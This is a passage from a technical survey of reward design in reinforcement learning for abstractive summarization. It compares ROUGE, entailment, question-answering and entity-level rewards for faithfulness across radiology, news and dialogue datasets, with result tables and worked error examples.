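| Maximum likelihood | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Fact reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The ROUGE reward alone raised factual F1 by 7.3 points at Stanford and 4.0 in Rhode Island, roughly 70% of the gain from the fact reward. Zhang and colleagues called this their most surprising result and concluded that optimising ROUGE can make summaries more correct even where no reliable fact extractor exists.

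Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 Stanford reports without knowing who or what had written them. They judged the summaries from the model trained on both rewards against those from the likelihood-trained baseline and against the human-written impressions.

| Model with both rewards | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, against baseline | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Fluency, against baseline | 7% | 60% | 33% |
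| Overall quality, against baseline | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Facts, against human | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Fluency, against human | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Overall quality, against human | 44% | 17% | 39% |

The reinforced model again lost some fluency, but the experts rated its factual accuracy higher than the baseline's and close to that of human radiologists. They did not rate the model trained on ROUGE alone, so the evidence about that model comes only from automatic metrics.

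One weakness of the automatic evidence is that Zhang and colleagues decided when to stop training each model by its average of ROUGE and factual F1 on held-out reports. The ROUGE-only model therefore benefited somewhat from the fact extractor, though probably not enough to account for a gain of 7.3 points.

Factual F1 also mixes faithfulness with completeness. The baseline wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its Stanford summaries, twice as often as the radiologists did. For one patient with worsening fluid in the lungs, that sentence was the entire summary. The main fault in such a summary is omission, which a reward for matching more of the reference is well suited to correcting. The model trained on both rewards used the sentence in 24% of its summaries. But some of its gains were in faithfulness. In a Rhode Island report, the baseline reported a lung problem that the findings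 described as no longer evident, while the reinforced model correctly reported no acute abnormality.

### Would the same work for news?

Zhang and colleagues chose radiology partly because its reports involve a limited range of facts with little ambiguity. Radiologists also write impressions in a compressed, fairly standard style. When a summary's wording differs from the reference, its facts therefore often differ too, and a correct summary is less likely to lose much overlap through paraphrase. The facts in news are not limited in this way, and a journalist can report a dismissal in dozens of ways. Zhang and colleagues regarded extending their fact extractor to general text as an unsolved problem.

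The references matter at least as much. A radiologist writes the impression from the findings, so a model can usually match it by reading the source carefully. In XSum, by contrast, most references contain details that the article doesn't support. CNN/Daily Mail is closer to radiology, since its highlights largely repeat the article. A ROUGE reward might improve faithfulness there, especially for a model whose summaries start out vague or careless, but the studies by Paulus, Scialom and their colleagues did not test this.

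An experiment on chat conversations suggests that overlap rewards leave much room to improve faithfulness outside medicine too. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on SAMSum, a set of messenger-style conversations with summaries by linguists. When they rewarded the model for ROUGE, BERTScore and suitable length, an automatic checker found support for 67% of its claims. When they added a language model's score for coverage, inference, faithfulness and conciseness to the reward, the share rose to 80% and ROUGE-1 fell from 48.9 to 47.4.

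Mei and colleagues give no faithfulness figure for the model before reinforcement learning, so the overlap rewards may have raised or lowered its faithfulness. The checker's percentages also call for some caution, since it found support for only 61% of GPT-5's claims. Still, it found support for 75% of the claims in the references, so the model rewarded for resembling them ended up less faithful than they were.

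### What replaced ROUGE

The 2017 and 2019 experiments used small recurrent networks. Later researchers have changed both the algorithm and the reward, and much of their work replaces self-critical training with group sampling using GRPO. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) explains that drawing a single sample per source makes the updates noisy and lets the model explore few alternatives.

Roit and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward for summaries that the source entails. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) used a reward based on fill-in-the-blank multiple-choice questions, and human judges found significantly fewer unfaithful errors. Stiennon and colleagues used a model of human preferences as the reward. On the resulting policy's summaries, ROUGE agreed with human choices 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Zhang, Li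 and colleagues based SUMONE's reward on a language model's scores for the precision and recall of the reconstructed history.

Overlap rewards are still used in radiology, particularly for the related task of writing a whole report from the X-ray image. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) uses a reward that combines ROUGE-L with three other measures of similarity to the reference. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) uses a reward closer to the 2019 fact reward, comparing the clinical observations, medical entities and relations between entities in the generated and reference reports.

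Guo and colleagues chose BLEU-4, a precision-based score for shared sequences of up to four words, because it varied little and tended to move in the same direction as clinical measures. Their model scored higher than earlier systems on both clinical measures and overlap. But they too used a factual score to help select the best version of the model during training, and they changed other parts of the method, so we cannot credit the gain to the overlap reward alone.

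## What is traded when sentences are first extracted and then rewritten?

When Paulus and colleagues used an overlap reward to train their model's choice of every word, the model wrote broken sentences. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) divides the task between two networks and uses the overlap reward only to choose sentences from the source. An extractor selects these sentences one at a time, and a rewriter, trained by imitation, compresses and paraphrases each of them. The design assumes that every sentence of the reference summary could have come from a single sentence of the source.

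### Training the two parts

CNN/Daily Mail doesn't mark which sentences of an article a summariser should extract, so Chen and Bansal made their own labels with ROUGE. For each reference sentence $s_t$, a program finds the source sentence $d_i$ with the highest ROUGE-L recall:

$$j_t = \arg\max_i \; \text{ROUGE-L}_{\text{recall}}(d_i, s_t)$$

Recall does not penalise length. A source sentence of 30 words that contains all eight words of a reference sentence in the right order has a recall of 1, although its F1 is only 0.42. Recall suits the extraction step because the rewriter can drop surplus words but cannot retrieve missing ones from the source.

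The extractor then learns by maximum likelihood to pick the labelled sentences. The rewriter, a separate network that can copy words from its input, learns from the same pairs to turn a source sentence into the matching reference sentence. Training both together from scratch would fail because an untrained extractor would give the rewriter irrelevant sentences and an untrained rewriter would make the extractor's rewards meaningless.

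Reinforcement learning comes last and changes only the extractor. The extractor samples a sentence, the rewriter *g* rewrites it, and the reward is the overlap between the result and the reference sentence at the same position:

$$r_t = \text{ROUGE-L}_{F_1}\big(g(d_{j_t}), s_t\big)$$

This time F1 is the better choice, because the rewritten sentence should be as short as the reference sentence. A critic supplies the baseline.

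The extractor must also learn when to stop. Chen and Bansal added a "stop" action, which the extractor can choose at every step instead of another sentence, and which earns a reward equal to the ROUGE-1 F1 of the whole summary. Each sentence beyond the number in the reference earns nothing and delays the reward for stopping, which loses 5% of its value with every step.

The rewriter stayed frozen during this stage because the extractor now sampled sentences that had no matching reference sentence, which made further imitation training impossible. Rewarding the rewriter with ROUGE as well did not improve the overall score, probably because a reward for single sentences encourages repetition between them. Freezing the rewriter also kept it from learning to raise its score at the expense of fluency.

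An optional final reranking step reduces repetition. The rewriter produces five versions of each sentence, and a program picks the combination with the fewest repeated word pairs.

| Part | Objective |
|---|---|
| Extractor, imitation | Pick the source sentences that cover the most reference words |
| Rewriter, imitation | Make the reference sentence probable, given its paired source sentence |
| Extractor, reinforcement | Maximise the ROUGE-L F1 of each rewritten sentence |
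| Stop action | Maximise the ROUGE-1 F1 of the whole summary |
| Reranking | Minimise repeated word pairs |

### What rewriting costs and gains

Chen and Bansal tested the extractor with and without the rewriter on CNN/Daily Mail.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| Extractor, imitation only | 40.17 | 18.11 | 36.41 |
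| Extractor, reinforced | 41.47 | 18.72 | 37.76 |
| Extractor (imitation only) and rewriter | 38.38 | 16.12 | 36.04 |
| Extractor (reinforced) and rewriter | 40.04 | 17.61 | 37.59 |
| The same with reranking | 40.88 | 17.80 | 38.54 |

Before reinforcement learning, the extractor did no better than a program that copies the first three sentences. The reward raised ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points when the extractor was used alone and by 1.7 points when the rewriter followed it. Rewriting lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.4 points, and reranking recovered more than half of that loss. On ROUGE-L, the reranked summaries scored higher than the extracts.

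In return, the rewriter shortened the summaries by roughly a quarter. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* reports an average of 94.5 tokens for the reinforced extractor's summaries, and later researchers measured an average of 72.1 for the rewritten and reranked ones. Some of the extracts' lead in ROUGE-1 may come from their length, because longer summaries tend to get higher F1 scores within this range.

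The rewritten summaries also copied less than the pointer-generator's. Of their four-word sequences, 31.6% did not occur in the source, compared with 9.7% for the pointer-generator and 78.2% for the reference summaries. But only 0.3% of their single words were new, so most of the new sequences must have come from leaving words out and joining the rest.

The pipeline was also faster than the pointer-generator because its rewriter handles all the extracted sentences in parallel. The pipeline summarised the 11,490 test articles in 0.68 hours, or 2 hours with reranking, compared with 12.9 hours for the pointer-generator.

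Three human raters per article compared the pipeline's reranked summaries with the pointer-generator's on 100 articles. They preferred the pipeline for relevance 137 times and the pointer-generator 120 times, with 43 ties. Readability was closer, at 133 to 128, so the frozen rewriter did avoid broken sentences. But the relevance question combined importance, correctness and lack of repetition, so a summary with a false statement could still win by covering more of the news.

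### Where errors get in

None of the pipeline's objectives compares the rewritten sentence with the source. An example in Chen and Bansal's paper shows the consequence. Lifeboat crews had rescued the Oxford women's rowing team from the Thames. According to one sentence of the article, the rowers got back safely to Putney and their sunken "eight", a racing boat, then went back to Oxford's base. Without reranking, the pipeline wrote that "the rowers were returned to oxford 's base". All of these words occur in the source sentence, but the rewriter gave the rowers the boat's destination.

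The matching reference sentence is "the sunken eight was recovered and returned to oxford 's base". The false sentence has eight words and the reference has eleven, counting the possessive as a separate word. Their longest common subsequence is six words, which gives a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.63. The true sentence "the rowers were returned safely to putney" would get only 0.33. With reranking, the pipeline chose the correct sentence about the boat, but only by luck, because the reranker only counts repeated word pairs.

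The extractor's reward includes the effects of bad rewriting, because the program calculates it after the sentences are rewritten. If a kind of sentence regularly comes out garbled and matches the reference summary poorly, the extractor can learn to avoid it, but it gets no such signal when the garbled version matches well.

The training pairs are another source of error. The program pairs each reference sentence with exactly one source sentence, even if the journalist combined several. In the rowing article, the reference explains what caused the "choppy conditions", but the source sentence with this explanation contains only "the conditions". The word "choppy" comes from the opening of the article. The rewriter learns from such a pair to add a detail that its input lacks. This detail is true, but the training loss would equally reward adding a name or number from elsewhere.

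The rewriter receives each sentence without its context. If an extracted sentence begins with "He denied it", the rewriter can keep the pronoun, which may then seem to refer to someone else in the summary, or replace it with a name that may be wrong. It also has no access to the rest of the summary, which is why repetition remained a problem.

### How many summaries contained errors?

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, asked crowdworkers to judge three systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The systems were the reranked pipeline, the pointer-generator and a "bottom-up" system, which first identifies key phrases in the source. Nine workers labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect given the article, and a statistical model merged their labels, giving more weight to reliable workers. A summary counted as incorrect if any of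 its sentences was incorrect. In a trial on 50 summaries, the merged labels agreed well with those of two researchers (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement).

| System | Incorrect summaries | ROUGE-1 | Average length | New four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 8% | 39.5 | 59.7 | 9.7% |
| Extractor and rewriter | 26% | 40.9 | 72.1 | 31.6% |
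| Bottom-up | 25% | 41.5 | 54.4 | – |

The system with the lowest ROUGE score made the fewest errors. With 100 summaries per system, the 18-point gap between the pipeline and the pointer-generator has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The absolute rates are less certain, because FRANK's annotators found mistakes in 26% of the pointer-generator's summaries on this dataset, over three times the rate in this comparison.

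Falke and colleagues attribute the difference to rewriting, because they consider both less accurate systems more abstractive than the pointer-generator. Length doesn't explain it, because the bottom-up system wrote the shortest summaries. Their explanation fits the example of the rowers, but the three systems also differ in other ways. The workers didn't judge the extracted sentences before they were rewritten, so the results don't show how many errors the rewriter added.

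The errors support this explanation. The pipeline and the bottom-up system often combined a subject and an object from different parts of a long sentence. Other errors involved numbers, misattributed quotations, or possibilities presented as fact. One article described what police cadets might learn "if" a judge approved new training materials. The pipeline left out the "if" and stated as fact that the materials "are approved by a federal judge".

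### Why an entailment check did not help in 2019

Falke and colleagues then tried to remove the errors without retraining the summariser. The pipeline can produce many alternative summaries of an article, and some of them may be correct when its first choice is not. They scored each summary *S*, consisting of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with an NLI classifier *N*:

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

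The formula scores each summary sentence by the highest probability that any single source sentence *d* in the article *D* entails it. It then averages these scores over the summary, and the summary with the highest average ranks first.

They first tested five classifiers on 107 articles for which the pipeline had produced both correct and incorrect summaries. Each article had five alternatives.

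| Summary chosen by | Incorrect choices |
|---|---|
| Pipeline's own ranking | 42.1% |
| Random choice | 50.7% |
| Decomposable attention (DA) | 51.4% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders (SSE) | 45.8% |
| ESIM | 39.3% |
| InferSent | 38.3% |
| BERT | 28.0% |

Of the models tested, only BERT, the one large pretrained language model, made a substantial difference. It wasn't available when the researchers ran the final test, so they used ESIM to choose among 100 alternative summaries for each test article. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM's choices corrected 11 summaries and made 14 incorrect, a difference small enough to be chance, which suggests that the check had no benefit.

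The classifiers were trained on general collections of sentence pairs, not news summaries, and they tended to treat shared words as entailment. In one article, a house built for a former Australian prime minister opened for inspection a day after his death. A summary sentence falsely described the home as "built for inspection", and all five classifiers gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. BERT gave the correct alternative 99%, but the other four gave it a lower probability than the false one.

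The number of alternatives probably mattered too. Among 100 summaries, a false one is more likely to get an undeservedly high score than among five, and the summary with the highest score is the one selected. A better classifier reduces this problem. The results for BERT already suggested that the method could work, although even then more than half of the avoidable errors remained.

### Changing the extractor's reward

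Other researchers kept the pipeline and replaced the reward. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, objected that sentences that each match the reference well can repeat one another and make a poor summary together. They therefore scored the whole summary after each new sentence and used the change as the reward:

$$r_t = R(s_1, \dots, s_t) - R(s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

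Here $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the rewritten sentences so far, and *R* is their joint ROUGE-L F1. The rewards add up to the score of the finished summary, so a sentence that repeats earlier content adds little or nothing to the total, or even lowers it.

To see how much choosing sentences as a set could matter, Bae and colleagues had the rewriter rewrite every source sentence, then used the reference to search for the best selection. Matching sentence by sentence gave a ROUGE-1 of 52.1, and searching for the best set of up to five sentences gave 55.5. The trained systems scored far below both. With the same extractor, switching from the sentence-level to the summary-level reward raised ROUGE-1 from 40.82 to 40.85, or from 41.58 to 41.90 with reranking. Their new BERT-based extractor probably contributed more, since it scored 42.3 before any reinforcement learning, about two points above its predecessor.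 Adding the rewriter lowered the reinforced BERT extractor's score from 42.8 to 41.0.

Jangra, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Extractor-Paraphraser based Abstractive Summarization*, wanted a reward that recognises paraphrases. They used word mover's distance, which measures how far the word embeddings of one sentence must travel to become those of another. For a distance *w* between the rewritten sentence and the reference sentence, the reward is

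$$r = \frac{2}{1 + e^{w/2}}$$

The reward is 1 for identical sentences and 0.54 for sentences at a word mover's distance of 2. When Jangra and colleagues put this reward into the original pipeline, ROUGE-1 hardly changed (from 40.88 to 40.82), while similarity by their own measure rose from 13.7 to 14.4. They acknowledge that a reward favours the metric it comes from. The choice of reward mattered even less when they also used word mover's distance to build the training pairs. Similarity was then 14.56 with a ROUGE reward and 14.60 with theirs.

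The one reported improvement in accuracy comes from an article about the murder of a student called Tong Shao. The ROUGE-rewarded pipeline named "shao li" as a person of interest, combining the victim's name with that of her boyfriend, Xiangnan Li. The new system got the name right. A single example is weak evidence, and the new reward still compares the summary with the reference instead of the source.

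Their other experiment addressed the missing context by giving the rewriter two source sentences at a time, so that it could combine facts from both. ROUGE-1 fell from 41.3 to 39.7, and the rewritten sentences closely resembled only one of the two inputs. This kind of rewriter apparently needs better training, not just more text, to use context.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* describes a larger change, a reward that doesn't use the reference summary. The researchers trained a model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The model takes a source and a summary as input, and was trained to give the better-rated of two summaries the higher score. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1. The researchers then trained the extractor on this score and left the rewriter unchanged.

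| Reward for the extractor | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1 to 3) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

Readers rated the summaries higher, but their ROUGE score fell. The test was small, with 20 articles and three raters. The raters judged faithfulness together with information, conciseness and grammar, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the summaries became more faithful. Part of the improvement probably came from less repetition, which the researchers did measure.

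The pipeline still made errors. One source sentence reported that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had been late for a workout and that his opponent, Manny Pacquiao, promised to be on time. The pipeline's summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. A new reward for the extractor can steer it away from sentences that the rewriter tends to garble, but it cannot train the rewriter to attribute statements to the right person.

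### Is it better not to rewrite?

When a system extracts sentences without rewriting them, a ROUGE reward can only change which source sentences appear in the summary. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an extractor of this kind on the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for the whole extract. It picks three sentences from a CNN article and four from a *Daily Mail* article. To make learning manageable, they computed a few high-scoring extracts for each article in advance and sampled from those.

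Narayan and colleagues' reinforced extractive system scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, barely above the pointer-generator's 39.5 and the 39.6 for the article's opening sentences. The difference was much larger when people had to answer questions using only a system's summary. Narayan and colleagues wrote 71 questions about 20 articles, based on the reference summaries. Readers of the reinforced extracts answered 66% of them, compared with 36% for the opening sentences and 29% for the pointer-generator. In a separate ranking for information and fluency, the reinforced extracts did not differ significantly from the human-written highlights.

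The question-answering test measured completeness, not faithfulness. It somewhat favoured the reinforced extractor because the questions came from the reference summaries, which the extractor had been rewarded for matching. The extractor also had a length advantage over the pointer-generator, whose summaries averaged only 62 words, but not over the opening sentences, which averaged 106.

A comparison in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* suggests that the pipeline's extractor was optimised for ROUGE so heavily that its extracts became worse for readers. Five people rated extracts from 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

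| Extractor | ROUGE-1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| From the pipeline, without the rewriter | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| From Narayan and colleagues | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 39.6 | 2.52 |

The ratings are in the opposite order to the ROUGE scores. The pipeline's extracts were the longest, and four of the 30 contained redundant sentences, which readers disliked. Poor sentence selection was therefore a problem for the pipeline, separate from the rewriter's errors.

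Copying a sentence preserves its wording, but readers may still take it to mean something different. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) argues that extracted content is not guaranteed to be faithful, and distinguishes five kinds of problem. The first two are incorrect and incomplete coreference, the link between a word such as "she" and the person it stands for. The next two are incorrect and incomplete discourse, the logical connection between sentences. The fifth is other misleading information.

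Suppose an article contains these three sentences:

- "The council planned to repair the bridge."
- "A developer offered to buy the land."
- "It withdrew the plan in May."

An extract of the last two sentences makes it look as if the developer withdrew a plan. If the extract contains only the last sentence, the reader can't tell who withdrew what. An extract can also break the discourse by placing a sentence that begins with "However" after one it wasn't meant to qualify.

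The entailment formula of Falke and colleagues would miss all of these problems because it compares each summary sentence with the source sentences one by one, and a copied sentence always has an exact match. A good rewriter could fix some of them by replacing "it" with "the council", but only if it had the context. The pipeline's rewriter doesn't have it, so it can pass on the problems of extraction and add errors of its own.

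### Writing first and selecting afterwards

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, reverse the order: they generate first and then extract. They have an existing model write 12 summaries of the same source and split these into sentences. A program then picks a fixed number of the sentences and arranges them in the order of the source. The system needs no reinforcement learning and no changes to the generator.

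Each candidate sentence *i* gets a score for how well it covers the source, $g_i$, and a score from the checker MiniCheck for how well the source supports it, $m_i$. Their weighted sum is its quality:

$$q_i = \lambda_{\text{cov}}\, g_i + \lambda_{\text{fact}}\, m_i$$

The main version of the program chooses sentences by means of a determinant, a number calculated from a table of their qualities and similarities. For two sentences with similarity *s* between 0 and 1, the determinant is essentially proportional to

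$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

Two good sentences with different content score highly, and two identical sentences score zero. The program adds one sentence at a time, choosing the one that makes the determinant largest. An alternative uses integer programming, with a score that adds up the sentences' qualities and subtracts a penalty for similar pairs.

Wang and colleagues left out any rewriting after selection because it could change facts that had already passed the checker. The older pipeline ended with an uncontrolled rewriting step.

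The results below are for CNN/Daily Mail, with BART as the generator. AlignScore and FactCC are checkers that are not used in the selection.

| | BART alone | Determinant | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.09 | 39.18 | 41.03 |
| MiniCheck | 94.96 | 97.73 | 97.62 |
| AlignScore | 91.55 | 94.63 | 94.46 |
| FactCC | 75.91 | 79.93 | 80.18 |

The rise in MiniCheck is weak evidence on its own, because the program selected sentences by that score. The gains on AlignScore and FactCC are better evidence, although different checkers can make the same mistakes. Integer programming reached nearly the same faithfulness scores as the determinant and kept almost two more points of ROUGE-1, so more than a third of the determinant's loss in overlap brought no measurable gain in faithfulness.

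The gains were larger where the generator was less reliable. On Multi-News, where each summary covers several related articles, selection raised the MiniCheck score of the generator PRIMERA from 63.1 to 85.4 but lowered its ROUGE-1 from 41.1 to 36.7.

Human judges also preferred the selected summaries. Students compared 100 pairs of summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, half based on BART and half on a Llama model, and chose the selected version 61 times and the direct one 26 times. On a scale from 1 to 5, consistency with the source averaged 4.47 for selected summaries and 4.03 for direct ones. Only one student judged each pair, so we can't tell how far different readers would agree.

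If none of the 12 summaries mentions an important fact, selection cannot add it. Generating so many candidates also takes more computing time. Mixing sentences from different summaries may disturb the flow, and the students rated the selected summaries slightly lower for coherence (4.36 against 4.42). Mixing can also bring back the faults of extraction. A sentence that begins with "he" may end up after a different man's name than in its original summary, and a checker that scores each sentence separately would not detect the error.

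## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for faithfulness?

Wang and colleagues used a checker to pick well-supported sentences from summaries that a model had already written. If the checker's score is used as the training reward instead, the model learns to write whatever scores well, so what it learns depends on how the checker works. Researchers have based such rewards on entailment, on questions and answers, and on the classification of individual names and numbers.

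### Checking the whole summary for entailment

Roit and colleagues point out that an entailment classifier needs only one pass through a network to score a summary, while question-based methods need several models or long generated texts.

An entailment reward is simple, but it gives the whole summary a single score and doesn't identify which word is wrong. It also doesn't measure whether the summary covers the important information. An article about the closing of a bridge entails "The council made a decision", so a summary consisting only of that sentence could earn the full reward.

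### Asking questions about the summary

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* introduced a check called QAGS, which has four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. A question generator reads the summary and writes questions that have these answers.
3. A question-answering model answers every question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
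4. The program compares the two answers by the words they share.

For the false summary "The company cut 900 jobs in March", QAGS might generate the question "How many jobs did the company cut?" The answer is "900" in the summary and "200" in the source, so the question scores zero, and the mismatch shows which word is wrong. But the faithful summary "Two hundred staff at the firm were dismissed" may also score zero, because "two hundred" and "200" have no word in common. QAGS also cannot detect omissions, since all its questions come from the summary.

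*Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization* (Gunasekara and colleagues, 2021) added a second set of questions, so that one set comes from the new summary and the other from the reference summary. As Roit and colleagues describe the method, the first set is used to detect inconsistencies and the second to test whether the new summary contains the important content. Both sets compare the new summary with the reference, so a detail the new summary shares with the reference counts as correct even if the source doesn't support it.

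QAGS is too slow for training. Nan, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, calculated that scoring six summaries of every CNN/Daily Mail training article would take 584 days on one graphics processor. Their own score, QUALS, is about 55 times as fast. A single language model generates questions together with their answers from the summary. The program then computes how probable the same pairs are when the model reads the source instead. For *M* pairs of a question *q* and an answer *a*,

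$$\text{QUALS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(LL_{\text{source}}(q_i, a_i) - LL_{\text{summary}}(q_i, a_i)\big)$$

where *LL* is the average log-probability of a pair's tokens. In one example, a summariser wrote that "AirAsia flight 4U 9525" had crashed. The article described an AirAsia crash without a flight number, and 4U 9525 was really the Germanwings flight that crashed in the French Alps. The question about the flight's name, with the answer "4U 9525", scored −2.615, so its tokens were on average about 14 times less probable given the article than given the summary. A question with the correct answer "AirAsia" scored −0.054, a factor of only 1.06.

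Nan and colleagues first tried ordinary policy-gradient training without a KL penalty. After a few hundred updates, the summaries were unintelligible, and the question-generating program could no longer produce meaningful questions from them. They then used QUALS only to sort summaries into good and bad examples. An article's good example was its reference summary, if it scored well, and its bad example was the worst-scoring of six summaries sampled from the model, if it scored badly. Training made the model more likely to produce the good examples and less likely to produce the bad ones. On XSum, they kept the best-scoring 30% of the references and the worst-scoring 30% of the bad examples. Only 6,492 of 203,540 articles had a summary in both groups.

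| | XSum: QAGS | XSum: ROUGE-1 | CNN/Daily Mail: QAGS | CNN/Daily Mail: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 29.8 | 45.2 | 82.8 | 44.2 |
| Examples sorted by QUALS | 34.4 | 44.7 | 84.8 | 44.4 |
| Examples sorted by ROUGE | 28.5 | 44.6 | 79.3 | 41.2 |

Sorting by ROUGE lowered even the ROUGE scores. Nan and colleagues suspect that the articles on which an imitation-trained model scores badly often have unsupported reference summaries, so concentrating on them does harm.

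QAGS resembles QUALS, so it is not a fully independent test. Human annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries from each dataset. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found the QUALS-trained model's summary more consistent with the article 18 times and less consistent 7 times. On XSum the counts were 18 and 9, a difference that could be due to chance. The remaining errors included words that no question had covered. One article reported 705 leaked emails and passwords. The imitation-trained model wrote "more than 700,000". The QUALS-trained model wrote "more than 705", which corrected the number but kept the qualifier.

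### Classifying each name and number

Cao and colleagues judged each entity (a name, place, date or number) separately, using two probabilities. The prior is the probability that a language model fills in the entity given only the rest of the summary, and the posterior is the probability given the source as well. False additions tend to have a low prior and a low posterior, while true additions often have a high posterior even though the entity does not occur in the source.

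Their classifier takes these two numbers, checks whether the entity occurs in the source, and looks up the 20 most similar entities in a human-labelled set. It separated true from false entities with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a rule that calls every entity absent from the source false. The method needs two language models and a set of human labels, but no questions. However, in a three-way test that also distinguished true additions from supported entities, the classifier found only 56% of the false additions.

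It also doesn't account for how entities relate to each other. The extract-then-rewrite pipeline wrote that the rescued rowers "were returned to oxford 's base", which mistakenly gave them the boat's destination but invented no entity. Cao and colleagues left errors of this kind, which misuse material from the source, out of their experiments.

Their training method uses the reference summaries, not summaries that the policy writes itself. The reward for each token is

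$$R = \begin{cases} -r & \text{if the token belongs to a false entity} \\ p(\text{token}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *p* is the token's probability under a model trained by imitation. The policy thus imitates the references except for the entities that the classifier labels false. The results on XSum were:

| | ROUGE-1 | Entities absent from source | True entities | True additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
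| Imitation only | 45.1 | 42.0% | 82.8% | 21.4% |
| Penalty *r* = 2 | 44.6 | 37.2% | 90.1% | 24.0% |
| Penalty *r* = 4 | 43.0 | 32.8% | 92.5% | 22.4% |

The last two columns come from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so they probably overstate the improvement. But scores from a separate checker, DAE, also rose, from 34.6 to 40.8 with the larger penalty.

Some recent systems still check entities. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a competition on writing meeting minutes in which one team trained BART using an "Entity Hallucination Index" that compares the named entities in the summary and the source. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses both MedCAT, a medical entity recogniser, and prompted language models to find unsupported content. A model revises the summary until the detector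 finds nothing more or a limit is reached. The feedback is also used to train models to prefer faithful summaries.

### Should a reward punish true additions?

Cao and colleagues designed their reward to avoid penalising true additions, which they consider useful background. Such additions made up just over half of the added entities they checked, or 48% if the total includes the 55 entities that misused source material. One article referred only to "Mr Juncker", and its summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps a reader who doesn't follow European politics.

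But Cao and colleagues found signs that the summariser had learned many such facts from XSum's training articles. One group of true additions appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training articles, but only 0.77 times in the ten most similar from CNN/Daily Mail. The false flight number 4U 9525 was also memorised from training, since several training articles covered the Germanwings crash. Memorised facts can also go out of date. A model trained on articles from before Juncker left office in 2019 could still call him president.

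The classifier was not accurate enough to make this distinction safely. When it labelled an entity as a true addition, it was right 61% of the time. A reward that does not penalise true additions needs a better source of facts than a language model's memory, such as the web search that Liu and colleagues gave their checkers. In some settings, even a correct addition is a fault. For example, a doctor who reads a summary of a patient's notes will assume everything in it comes from the notes.

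### An entailment reward with an anchor

Roit and colleagues tested a strict reward, which allows no additions, in 2023. Their policy started as a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on reference summaries. A classifier of the same size supplied the reward. Every token gets an entailment reward of zero except the last, the end-of-summary marker, which gets the logarithm of the entailment probability *P*. A weight α mixes this with a KL term. Over a whole summary, the reward is

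$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(x,y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty then becomes quite simple, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. The policy gives each summary a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\; P(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 when α = 0.1 and 4 when α = 0.2. If the anchor model assigns two summaries equal probability and their entailment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the ideal policy prefers the better-supported one by about 198 to 1 when α is 0.1, and by about 10 to 1 when α is 0.2. Only the anchor model's factor favours summaries that include important content, so the policy's preference for relevant content comes entirely from imitation.

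Roit and colleagues reported two settings and did not call either the right one. The setting with weak anchoring used α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, while the one with strong anchoring used α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random the word choice is, and the higher temperature let the policy try summaries further from the references. Part of the difference in results is therefore due to temperature.

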